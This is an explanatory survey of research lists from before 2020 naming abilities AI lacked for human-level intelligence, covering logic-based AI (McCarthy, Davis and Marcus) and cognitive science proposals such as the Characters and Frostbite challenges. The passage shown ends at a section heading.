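# What AI researchers thought was missing before 2020: where their lists agreed, where they differed, and what happened to the items

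## What is a list of missing AI capabilities, and who wrote them before 2020?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of building machines, nearly always computer programs, that do things for which people need intelligence. Its founders wanted machines that could do all of those things. John McCarthy named the field in a 1955 proposal, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012). In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) recalled that every early worker aimed for human-level AI, and that AI as an industry with limited aims arrived only in the 1970s. The field did not reach human level in the rest of the century, and some researchers began to list the obstacles.

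A gap list is a published list of abilities that its author thought AI lacked and would need for human-level intelligence. An early example is *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later counted five research areas in it: search, three ways of controlling search (pattern recognition, learning and planning), and induction. Brooks adapted Minsky's title for a list of his own in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018). He said his list might soon prove wrong, but he was fairly confident that if it did, the cause would be something most researchers had not yet heard of.

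An entry on a gap list claims that a machine needs the ability to match people and that the methods of the day cannot supply it. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a 2019 collection of such arguments by the research group AI Impacts, points out that a reader can reject either claim. For example, one sceptic might remove the understanding of cause and effect from the list on the grounds that a machine could do every job without it, while another might remove it on the grounds that it will come by itself once the training data grow large enough.

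"Human-level AI" has no agreed meaning. AI Impacts used a threshold from a survey of researchers, which is met when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that counting skills this way doesn't measure intelligence, because a developer with enough data can train a system to do almost any task well. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A machine could pass the survey's threshold while needing a thousand times more practice than a child. It would then have every capability on one author's list but still lack most of those on another's.

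Most authors wrote their lists to tell colleagues what to work on. McCarthy's 1998 lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, set out to describe the tasks that remained whatever method a researcher preferred. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, reasoned that knowing what AI can hardly do shows where the effort should go. Others wrote to criticize a rival method. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, wanted "to temper some irrational exuberance" about deep learning. A list could also serve as a forecast, since many hard, unsolved problems suggest that human-level AI is far off. Brooks suspected it would take hundreds of years. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2018 expected it much sooner, with median answers giving a 50% chance of its arrival by some date between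 2040 and 2060.

These purposes probably shaped what went on the lists. A critic looks for whatever the rival method does worst, and a researcher with a half-finished tool tends to notice the problem it fits. The clearest example is *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), which lists seven tasks that Pearl considered beyond the machine learning of the day. Causal modelling, a field he had done much to create, had already accomplished all seven. He could still be right about the gap, but an ability's presence on a single list is weak evidence that machines need it.

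### The four schools

The two oldest approaches to AI developed at the same time. Chauvet (2018) recounts in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a device that loosely imitated nerve cells, in 1957. In the same year, Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on the Logic Theorist, a program that soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

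Logic-based AI belongs with the Logic Theorist. Its researchers write what a machine knows in symbolic logic, a notation with exact rules for deriving statements from other statements. In a toy example from Brooks, a program is told that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, and it concludes that Fluffy is a mammal. The program would run exactly the same way with "g0537" in place of "cat" throughout, because it only checks whether two symbols are the same. Brooks regards this as the critical weakness of the approach, since a person has to connect the symbols to real cats. McCarthy's *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000) extends the idea to a whole agent, which represents its world, goals and present situation as sentences in logic and acts by inferring that an action suits its goals. On this view, intelligence consists mostly of knowing things and drawing the right conclusions from them.

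Two of the lists come from this school. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy concedes that people do not seem to think in logic but defends it as the best tool so far. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, deals with common sense, which is everyday knowledge of objects, people and events, and the ability to reason with it in situations that nobody prepared in advance. Davis also surveyed the logical approach at length in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2017). The 2015 paper fits this school somewhat loosely because it also reviews rival approaches, and in it Davis and Marcus complain that the mathematical work has produced a great deal of theory and few applications.

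Neural networks descend from the perceptron, and the other three schools all define themselves partly by their attitude to neural networks. A neural network consists of connected simple units, each of which turns several numbers into one. In the version that Brooks describes, a unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … xₙ by weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ and adds the results to get a sum s. It then converts s to a number between 0 and 1 with the function f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights hold everything the network has learned. To train the network, engineers show it an example whose right answer they know, such as a photograph of a cat, and measure the error in its output. Backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and each weight is adjusted slightly to reduce it. The engineers repeat this with more examples, perhaps millions of times.

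Deep learning is the same procedure with many layers of units between input and output. It became the dominant approach in the field after 2012, when a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton nearly halved the best previous error rate on the hardest object recognition test of the time. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, and Marcus notes that they trained it on roughly a million images from about a thousand categories.

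Cognitive scientists study how the human mind works, using experiments and computer models checked against people's behaviour. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere spent years on one such model, ACT-R, which they meant to cover human thinking as a whole. Their list, *The Newell Test for a Theory of Cognition* (2003), adapts Allen Newell's criteria for judging any theory of the mind. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, starts from research on infants and children. It describes thinking as building models of the world, which people use to explain what they see and to imagine what might have happened instead. It contrasts this with pattern recognition, where prediction comes first.

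The cognitive scientists were therefore answering a slightly different question from everyone else: which capabilities people have. A machine may not need all of them. Lake and colleagues say their article has little bearing on AI that isn't meant to resemble human thought, and they quote the usual objection from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, that powered flight succeeded once inventors stopped copying birds.

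The critics of deep learning shared a target, but their own methods had little in common. Marcus came from the psychology of language and wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of earlier AI. Pearl worked on the mathematics of cause and effect, and thought the mark of human intelligence was the ability to answer questions such as "What if I had acted differently?" Brooks built robots and cared about whether a machine could look after itself in the world. François Chollet was a deep learning insider, a Google engineer who had written Keras, a software library for building neural networks. These critics did not reject deep learning for every use. Marcus compared it to a power screwdriver, one tool needed alongside others such as hammers and wrenches.

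Chollet's particular complaint was about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers on which any system can be scored. Benchmarks are cheap to run and the same for everybody, and Chollet credits them with much of the field's progress. But programs can also score well on them by taking shortcuts. Mitchell describes reading tests on which programs outscored people, though she judged their general reading ability to be still far below human level. On some of these tests, a program could score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.

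Reinforcement learning researchers build systems that act, receive a numerical reward based on how well they did, and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. A central quantity is Q(s, a), the total reward a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses as well as possible from then on. A "model-free" system estimates such values, or a rule for acting, directly from experience, while a "model-based" one first learns how its surroundings respond to its actions and then plans ahead. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind combined a model-free method with a deep network. Given only the screen and score of old Atari video games, the system matched or beat human players on many of them.

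Researchers in this school see intelligence as success at reaching goals. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter drew on some 70 earlier definitions to define it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote the school's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, whose second edition (2018) ends with unsolved problems. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, published *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* with three colleagues in 2017.

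The list in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), the third in the reinforcement learning school, fits there awkwardly. The reason to include it is Russell's research. He worked with Ronald Parr on reinforcement learning for hierarchical action, in which a learner treats a long string of movements as a single step, and with Eric Wefald on how a program with limited time should choose what to compute. Both problems reappear among the book's missing abilities. But Russell has also worked on logic and probability, and the book is mainly about keeping AI under human control. Another reader could fairly place him with the logicians. The school's vote for a gap should count for less when it depends on Russell alone.

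### The eleven lists

A list qualified if it appeared by the end of 2019, named several missing abilities, and had human-level intelligence as its target. The date limits hindsight, because GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, changed many researchers' expectations of neural networks. Requiring several abilities excludes papers about a single weakness, such as the 2017 experiments by Lake and Marco Baroni on whether networks could combine familiar parts in new ways. The eleven lists are only a selection, since other documents also meet these criteria, perhaps including McCarthy's draft *What's Left to Do in Artificial Intelligence* (1988).

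| School | List | Year | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-based AI | McCarthy | 1996; journal version 2007 | Essay on the route to human-level AI |
| Logic-based AI | Davis and Marcus | 2015 | Review of work on common sense |
| Cognitive science | Anderson and Lebiere | 2003 | Criteria for theories of the mind |
| Cognitive science | Lake and colleagues | 2017; draft 2016 | Proposal for machines that learn as people do |
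| Critics of deep learning | Marcus | 2018 | Critique in ten points |
| Critics of deep learning | Pearl | 2018 | Case for causal models |
| Critics of deep learning | Brooks | 2018 | Four linked essays on a personal website |
| Critics of deep learning | Chollet | 2019 | Definition of intelligence, with a benchmark |
| Reinforcement learning | Hassabis and colleagues | 2017 | Review of neuroscience and AI |
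| Reinforcement learning | Sutton and Barto | 2018 | Textbook |
| Reinforcement learning | Russell | 2019 | Book for general readers |

The spread across schools matters because earlier collections covered the schools unevenly. AI Impacts matched missing capacities to the people who named them, drawing on cognitive scientists, critics of deep learning, and Davis and Marcus, but it cited neither McCarthy nor any of the reinforcement learning lists.

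The eleven lists represent fewer than eleven independent opinions. Marcus helped write two of them, one from logic-based AI and one from the critics of deep learning, so some of the agreement between those schools may be his own view counted twice. His 2018 paper also thanks Davis and Chollet for comments and relies on the work of Lake and colleagues. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, reprints another list by Marcus in full.

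The lists also respond to different systems. Nine date from 2015 to 2019 and address the image classifiers, game-playing programs and translation programs of those years. These systems changed quickly. When Davis and Marcus tested sentences on Google Translate in June 2015, they noted that the same query could give different results minutes apart. Marcus put the words "thus far" in nine of his ten headings. McCarthy (2007), a journal article whose first version dates from 1996, responds to the slow theorem-proving programs of the 1990s. More boldly than Marcus, McCarthy claimed that any approach to human-level AI would face the problems he listed. A gap listed in both 1996 and 2018 had persisted through two decades of new methods, while one that appears only in 2018 may just reflect a shortcoming of the networks then in use.

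Most of the systems that have tested these judgements are large language models, which hardly anyone on the roster was writing about. A large language model is a very big neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They then usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems.

Three questions remain. Which abilities did nearly every school call missing, and which did only one or two schools call missing? What had happened to each by late 2026? And were the gaps the schools agreed on harder or easier to close than the rest, as far as we can tell from eleven overlapping lists?

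## What did logic-based AI say was missing?

McCarthy's list starts from a contrast between two kinds of problem. In the first kind, a bounded problem, a person has decided in advance what matters. An astronomer who predicts a comet's path from Newton's law of gravity has usually ignored the solar wind and the gas escaping from the comet, and needs a new theory if these turn out to matter. Most AI programs had the same restriction. Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, had concepts for diseases, symptoms and drugs, but none for doctors or events in time.

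McCarthy thought the key to human-level AI was to build systems that could operate in what he called the common sense informatic situation, which people usually face. In this situation, there is no limit in advance on which facts may be relevant, the known facts are incomplete, and nobody can fully work out the consequences of an action. He complained that many colleagues had redefined AI in a way that left this part of the work to people.

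His example came from an article about grading physics exams. The exam asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. Students are supposed to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom and calculate the height from the difference. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A student could also ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

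A program that grades these answers needs Galileo's law for the dropped barometer, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. A fall of three seconds gives a height of about 44 metres. To use the formula, the program must also know that buildings have roofs and what shapes buildings come in. The janitor answer depends on different facts, about what janitors know and what they might accept as payment. No programmer could list in advance every fact that an answer might depend on. Students who give the expected answer turn the open problem into a bounded one by inferring from the setting that only air pressure counts. McCarthy wanted machines to do this themselves, and he expected a useful formal account of relevance to be hard to find.

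### The closing list

McCarthy ended with seven items: common sense knowledge, adequate languages for expressing it, elaboration tolerance, nonmonotonic reasoning, contexts as objects, introspection, and action. He thought human-level AI almost certainly also needed new ideas, and he wrote in the 2007 abstract that reaching it would take "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years".

Much common sense knowledge uses concepts without exact boundaries. There is no fact about whether many rocks belong to Mount Everest, but it is still true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed the mountain in 1953, and that McCarthy never set foot on it. A machine has to reach firm conclusions like these from imprecise concepts, and McCarthy considered it a waste of time to define them precisely.

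McCarthy called a language adequate if it could express what a person or robot is able to find out. Physicists describe wind with equations for the velocity of the air at every point, but someone standing outdoors knows only that the wind is strong, gusty and roughly from the west. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy also asked what he knew about his pocket knife that let him recognize it by touch. He thought researchers were not close to having a language that could express such knowledge.

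Nonmonotonic reasoning means drawing conclusions that one may withdraw when new facts arrive. For example, a traveller who plans to drive to the airport assumes that no accident will block the road, and changes the plan on hearing of one. Ordinary mathematical logic doesn't allow such withdrawals, because if premises T imply a conclusion B, they still imply B when any further premise is added. McCarthy had invented one of the main logics for nonmonotonic reasoning, circumscription, which can be used to assume that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. He said that these logics had so far been moderately successful.

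Treating contexts as objects means that a program can refer to the setting in which a statement is true. McCarthy wrote ist(c, p) for "proposition p is true in context c". In the context of a physics exam, a barometer is an instrument for measuring pressure, while in a wider context it can also serve as a weight or a bribe. A program that can name both contexts can move from one to the other when the first is too narrow. Introspection is a program's ability to examine its own internal states. An introspective program could evaluate how well it is using its computing time, or infer that it lacks the information to solve a problem and should look for more.

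### Missionaries, cannibals and oars

Elaboration tolerance is McCarthy's term for the ability to take in a new fact about a problem without starting over. McCarthy (2003) studied it in *Elaboration Tolerance* using an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in one boat that holds two people, and the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. The goal is to get all six across alive.

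The computer scientist Saul Amarel had described each stage of the puzzle with three digits giving the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. A student can easily write a program that searches through the permitted crossings. One solution starts with two cannibals rowing over (331 → 310) and takes eleven crossings.

The puzzle changes if there is one oar on each bank. One person can cross with a single oar, but two people need both. A cannibal can row over alone, fetch the second oar and row back, after which the old solution works. In Amarel's digits this trip is 331 → 320 → 331. It appears to change nothing because none of the digits records where the oars are, so somebody has to redesign the program.

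McCarthy's version, in logic, did not fix in advance which objects a situation could contain, so he could handle the oars by adding a sentence that blocks the normal result of a crossing when the boat carries more people than oars. Other changes were harder. In one of his roughly 20 variants, a missionary is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. The easy solution was to rewrite the rule about the boat's capacity so that it didn't count him. McCarthy called this "education by brain surgery" because it requires knowing exactly how the old rule is written. He admitted he did not know how to write a version that would tolerate even most of the variants.

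People understand such changes at once, even when they get the new puzzle wrong. McCarthy, for example, wrote that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross in a boat that held three people, but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each could.

### Actions and their effects

Under "action", McCarthy collected three problems that researchers had met when they tried to describe events in logic.

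The frame problem is how to avoid stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, a program has one rule about how painting an object affects its colour and another about how moving it affects its position. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden, but it can't prove that the object is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

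The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action depends on. Airline passengers must have a ticket and wear clothes, but travel agents don't mention the clothes. A program should likewise assume that unstated conditions hold unless it has evidence otherwise.

The side effects of actions cause the ramification problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a man walking into a room. The direct effect is that he is now in the room, but his shirt is too, an indirect effect that nobody would think to list.

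McCarthy had hoped a simple theory of what is abnormal would solve all three problems. It failed when he tried it, though he still expected a single mechanism to work eventually. He also wanted programs to reason about several actors, simultaneous events and continuous change. He wrote that there was clearly a long way to go.

### The largest gap

McCarthy considered the largest gap to be in heuristics, the rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising possibilities, though his closing list does not include it. General theorem-proving programs ran very slowly, and faster programs used heuristics that suited only one kind of task. In many applications, computers were fast enough to hide this weakness.

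In another variant of the river puzzle, each traveller has a different hat, and they may exchange hats. Six people can wear six hats in 720 ways, so a program that tries every exchange has far more to search through, and the extra searching is useless. A person would accept the advice to look for a solution without any hat changes. McCarthy wanted to give programs this kind of advice in sentences, and in 1959 he had proposed a program called the Advice Taker that would accept it. Almost 40 years later, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had managed to make a start. Ideally, a general reasoning program with good advice would run at some fixed fraction of the speed of a specialized one, perhaps a twentieth.

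McCarthy may have left heuristics off the list because he thought other problems had to come first. He thought how knowledge is represented was more fundamental, because the form of the representation would determine what the heuristic problems looked like.

### What Davis and Marcus added

McCarthy said little about how much everyday knowledge researchers had already covered. Davis and Marcus reviewed that coverage in 2015 and found substantial progress in four areas, with clear limits in each.

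| Area | An inference that programs could handle | What remained difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Lassie is a dog and dogs are mammals, so Lassie is a mammal | Abstract categories with uncertain boundaries, such as "event" and "process" |
| Time | Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, so he died first | Working out when the events in a news story happened |
| Actions and change | What follows from one actor's actions in a fully known, predictable world | Connecting levels of description, such as cutting a courgette and cooking for a partner's parents |
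| Rising and falling quantities | Gas in a closed container gets hotter, so its pressure rises | Shapes, such as why an American football won't roll smoothly end over end |

They found much less progress in other areas. Researchers were far from fully understanding physical processes, communication, plans or dealings between people, and had done little work on the everyday understanding of biology or social institutions.

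Ordinary scenes can also be surprisingly complicated. In *The Godfather*, Tom Hagen has the severed head of Jack Woltz's horse put in Woltz's bed. Viewers understand that Hagen expects Woltz to realize both who was responsible and that Hagen could have him killed just as easily if he doesn't cooperate. Logicians had analysed a dozen variants of a puzzle in which children with muddy foreheads reason about what the others know, but according to Davis and Marcus, nobody knew how to represent the threat to Woltz.

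Another difficulty is that common sense may consist largely of rare cases, as Davis and Marcus suspected. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts say so, and the robot will rarely need to know. It is also unclear how general each rule should be. A pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole, and perhaps the same rule should cover nails in wood and spades in soil, but it should not cover a pin dipped in water, which leaves no lasting hole.

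Collecting more facts had not solved these problems. In 1984 the CYC project began entering common sense knowledge by hand, a task planned to take ten years. By 2015 its research version contained five million facts, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. NELL, a program that gathered facts from the web, had found 9,047 instances of "amphibian" but none of "poem". Davis and Marcus added that a little common sense is often of little use, so developers gained little until a system was complete.

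### Would any approach face these problems?

McCarthy claimed that other approaches would face the same problems, even if their researchers had never mentioned elaboration tolerance. He wrote of those researchers that "maybe they just haven't noticed it yet". If he was wrong, part of his list describes problems with one method and is little evidence of what machines in general lacked.

The frame problem in its original form is specific to logic-based AI. Researchers who build robots without sentence-like representations don't have to deal with it in their daily work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have more or less solved it with rules under which things stay the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. The demand for adequate languages is also specific to logic-based AI, because a programmer has to design such a language only for a machine that stores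 its knowledge in sentences.

A broader version of the frame problem is harder to dismiss. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is but can ignore the room's temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too. A robot with as many beliefs as a person can't check them all after every movement, so it needs some way to find the relevant ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Some philosophers argue that neural networks also face this version of the frame problem. Brooks's robots didn't store descriptions of the world, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, thought they only avoided the problem, because they responded to a fixed set of features in their surroundings. In McCarthy's terms, they were still working in a bounded situation.

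Statistical programs also made mistakes because they lacked common sense knowledge. Davis and Marcus gave Google Translate the sentences "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working", and it correctly chose two different German verbs. It relied on which words often occur near each other. When Davis and Marcus put several words between the noun and "working", it swapped the verbs, so in the German translations the telephone was labouring and the electrician was functioning properly.

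Revising conclusions is an equally general requirement, but logic is not the only way to meet it. A probabilistic program can lower the probability of a statement that had seemed likely when new evidence makes another statement certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilistic methods were clearly preferable to nonmonotonic logic in many applications by the end of the 1980s. The same entry says that Minsky criticized logic in 1974 over efficient reasoning, large stores of knowledge and the flexible revision of beliefs, and that most AI researchers would now see these as challenges for every research programme, including his own.

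Language models allow a more direct test, because nobody writes frame axioms for them. In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) described eight artificial worlds in English and asked four models what was true after up to 19 actions. On average, the models correctly answered about 74% of the questions about an object's properties. The researchers then added indirect effects. For example, a block counts as clear if nothing is on top of it, and as stable if it is clear and on the table, so moving one block can change whether another is clear or stable. GPT-4o solved none of the questions with such effects, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 18.4%.

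Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the results show that side effects could make a system with no built-in logic fail. They don't settle the larger question, because Handa and colleagues bounded the problems by supplying the rules of each world in advance, whereas the qualification problem arises from a condition that nobody has stated. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) comes closer to the philosophers' version of the frame problem by presenting it to language models as a prompt in ordinary language.

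McCarthy's case was weaker on what a solution must contain than on the problems themselves. In 2000 he wrote that a program would need "more than a set of weights" to learn many important concepts. That claim is hard to maintain now that large language models have learned a very wide range of concepts by adjusting weights. They also take in new facts about a problem in English. McCarthy thought that English, read by someone with ordinary background knowledge, was more tolerant of such additions than any logic he had been able to write.

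## What did cognitive scientists say was missing?

McCarthy's list describes what a finished machine should be able to do. The cognitive scientists also cared about how the machine acquired those abilities. Their standard was the child, who learns new words and games from very little experience. In 1950 Alan Turing had suspected that building a child-machine and educating it would be easier than copying an adult mind, and he pictured the child's mind as a notebook with lots of blank sheets. Lake and colleagues also took the child as their model, but they doubted that a child's mind starts out so blank.

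They mainly contrasted recognizing patterns with building models. For example, a network can learn from many pictures which towers of wooden blocks will fall. Someone with a model of blocks and gravity can also predict what would happen if two blocks were stuck together, the table shook, or the blocks were made of ice.

Researchers at Facebook had trained a network called PhysNet on the first of these tasks. It did better than people on computer-generated images and as well as people on real ones, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn one judgement about stacks of two to four cubes. Lake and his co-authors weren't sure whether such networks could become as flexible as people without simulating the objects, and they proposed two tests to show the difference.

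### The Characters Challenge

The Characters Challenge is to build a machine that can learn as much about an unfamiliar handwritten character from one example as a person can. After seeing the character once, a person can write it, divide it into strokes, and invent another that looks as if it belongs to the same alphabet. By 2012 the best neural networks were close to human performance on MNIST, the standard test of handwriting recognition, misreading only 0.2% of the test digits, but MNIST supplies 6,000 training examples of each digit.

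It grew out of a 2015 experiment. For *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum collected drawings of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In the basic test, a participant saw one image of a new character and had to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. Forty people had an average error rate of 4.5%. A convolutional network, the type of neural network then dominant in image recognition, had an error rate of 13.5%, and another network designed to learn from single examples had one of 8.0%.

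The researchers' own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), made 3.3%. BPL represents a character as a procedure for drawing it, with strokes, smaller movements within each stroke, and rules for where one stroke starts relative to another. If ψ is the procedure, θ is one particular drawing and I is the resulting image, then

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ).

The first factor is the probability of the procedure itself, the second covers variation between drawings of the same character, and the third covers how ink turns into pixels. To recognize a character, BPL searches for the procedures most likely to have produced the example, then calculates how well they account for each of the 20 candidates.

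BPL could also draw characters. Judges who saw nine versions of a new character drawn by people and nine drawn by BPL identified BPL's set only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When people and BPL invented new characters in the style of a given alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. They did better when they watched films of the drawing process, at 59%.

BPL and the networks had been trained on 30 other alphabets. When they were trained on only five, BPL's error rate rose to about 4% and the convolutional network's to 22–24%. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum defended the smaller set as closer to human experience, since most people know only one or a few alphabets. They also complained that nobody had yet attempted all five original tasks with a single new program.

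The comparison favoured BPL in two ways. BPL was trained on recordings of pen movements, whereas the networks were trained only on the images, and its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of knowledge makes fast learning possible, but weaker evidence that a network couldn't learn it without having it built in.

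### The Frostbite Challenge

The second test is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe turns it blue and adds a piece to an igloo. The player must complete the igloo and reach it before time runs out. Fish are worth points, and birds, bears and the water are deadly.

DeepMind's Atari system, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), reached human level on 29 of 49 games, but not on Frostbite. The professional player used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours. The DQN had about 924 hours of play, or 38 days, and went over each frame roughly eight more times, but it scored less than 10% of what the professional did. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, though they also learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and had reached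 only 19% after 116 hours.

Two of the authors, Ullman and Tenenbaum, tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The professional had averaged 4,335. The trial was informal, both players had helped to design the challenge, and their scores came from single sessions while the professional's was an average of 30. But these limitations don't matter much given the large difference between minutes and hundreds of hours of practice.

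Speed was only half of the complaint. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately play it with a different goal:

- get the lowest possible score
- beat a friend, but only just, so as not to embarrass them
- touch every ice floe exactly once
- finish each level at the last possible moment
- teach someone else to play well

The DQN would have to train again for each new goal, because the values it had learned, Q(s, a), are wrong once the reward changes. A model of how floes, birds and igloos behave stays correct whatever the player's goal. Lake and colleagues said that even changing the colours of the objects would have ruined the DQN's play.

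### What infants expect of objects and people

What did people bring to Frostbite that the DQN lacked? Part of the answer, on this view, is knowledge that infants already have.

Infants can't report what they believe, so psychologists measure surprise. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes this method and adapts it to test AI. The infant watches two events, one possible and one impossible. In one pair, a ball rolls behind two pillars with a gap between them. In the impossible version, it disappears behind the first pillar and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap. If infants look longer at this version, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to follow a continuous path. The two events have to be closely matched because looking time is indirect evidence.

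By two months, and perhaps earlier, infants expect objects to keep existing, hold together, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another. At around six months, they have different expectations for liquids and solids. By their first birthday, they understand more about how objects support, contain and collide with one another. Lake and his co-authors call this knowledge intuitive physics. One theory they favour is that people run a rough mental simulation, much like the physics software in a video game. The predictions of such a simulation closely match adults' judgements about whether a tower of blocks will fall.

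Intuitive psychology is the corresponding knowledge about people and animals. Infants expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently, and from about three months they distinguish a character who hinders others from a neutral one. People may assume that others choose sensible means to their ends, and reason backwards from what others do to what they want and believe. This is a simpler explanation than a set of cues, such as disliking whoever blocks somebody's path, because a theory based on cues needs another exception for each case. For example, if B keeps A away from a box that contains something harmful, B is protecting A if A doesn't know about the harm, but is being paternalistic if A knows and wants the box anyway.

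This also explains why two minutes of video helped so much. A viewer who sees an expert avoid the birds can infer that they are dangerous without first losing a life. Lake and colleagues conceded that if human psychology turned out to be a collection of cues, deep learning could probably learn it from data.

### Learning a lot from a little

Children learn nine or ten new words a day from when they begin to speak until the end of high school, often from a few examples per word. Neural networks of the time learned from image collections with hundreds or thousands of pictures per category. Lake and his co-authors attributed children's ability to learn from fewer examples to compositionality, causal models and learning-to-learn.

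Compositionality means building and understanding new combinations from known parts and rules. An adult who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can describe it as two wheels joined by a platform, which supports a post with handlebars. The adult already knows these parts from scooters and motorcycles, so there is little left to learn. Image networks had a limited form of compositionality, since their deeper layers respond to parts of objects. In the handwriting experiment, a version of BPL limited to a single stroke had an error rate of 14.0%, compared with 3.3% for the full model.

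The parts also have to make sense together. A causal model represents what causes what, and can be used to work out what would happen if something were different. Wood and money both burn, but people associate "flammable" more closely with wood because of the role each plays in the world. In experiments, what people knew about the causes of a category's features changed how they classified new examples, and how they learned to write a character affected how they later perceived it. Captions written by neural networks often named the right objects in a photograph but were wrong about the forces acting on them or what the people in it were thinking.

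Learning-to-learn means that learning earlier tasks speeds up learning later ones. It is close to what machine learning researchers call transfer, which means using what a system learned from one task or kind of data on another. A single drawing of a character doesn't show how much other people's drawings of it will differ. BPL had to learn that from other alphabets, and its error rate rose to 11.0% when the researchers removed this knowledge.

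Neural networks could also transfer what they had learned to new tasks, but less well than people. A system called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play per game. It could then play a new game for one or two million frames, or roughly five to nine hours, and reach a score that might otherwise have taken four or five million frames. Lake and his co-authors found, anecdotally, that people reached that score in a few minutes.

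### Planning and habit

The last ingredient is a way to act fast without giving up a rich model. Such models are slow to use, yet people grasp a new scene in a fraction of a second.

Here the cognitive scientists drew on reinforcement learning. The brain seems to have something like a model-free system. Certain dopamine neurons fire in proportion to the difference between an animal's expected and actual reward, and model-free programs use the same quantity to adjust their estimates. There is also considerable evidence for a model-based system, which plans. With practice, planned behaviour becomes automatic. Lake and colleagues suggested that the model-based system might train the model-free one by simulating experience for it, possibly during sleep or quiet rest. Similarly, a neural network in a machine could learn to make quick guesses that a slower model would refine.

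AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, already combined a network that proposed moves with a search through possible continuations. But it had trained on 160,000 human games and had probably learned from 100 million or more against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A skilled human player can also adapt to variants of Go, such as a board with holes or a game won by the first capture, but AlphaGo's programmers would have had to alter and retrain it for many of them.

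### Was the comparison fair?

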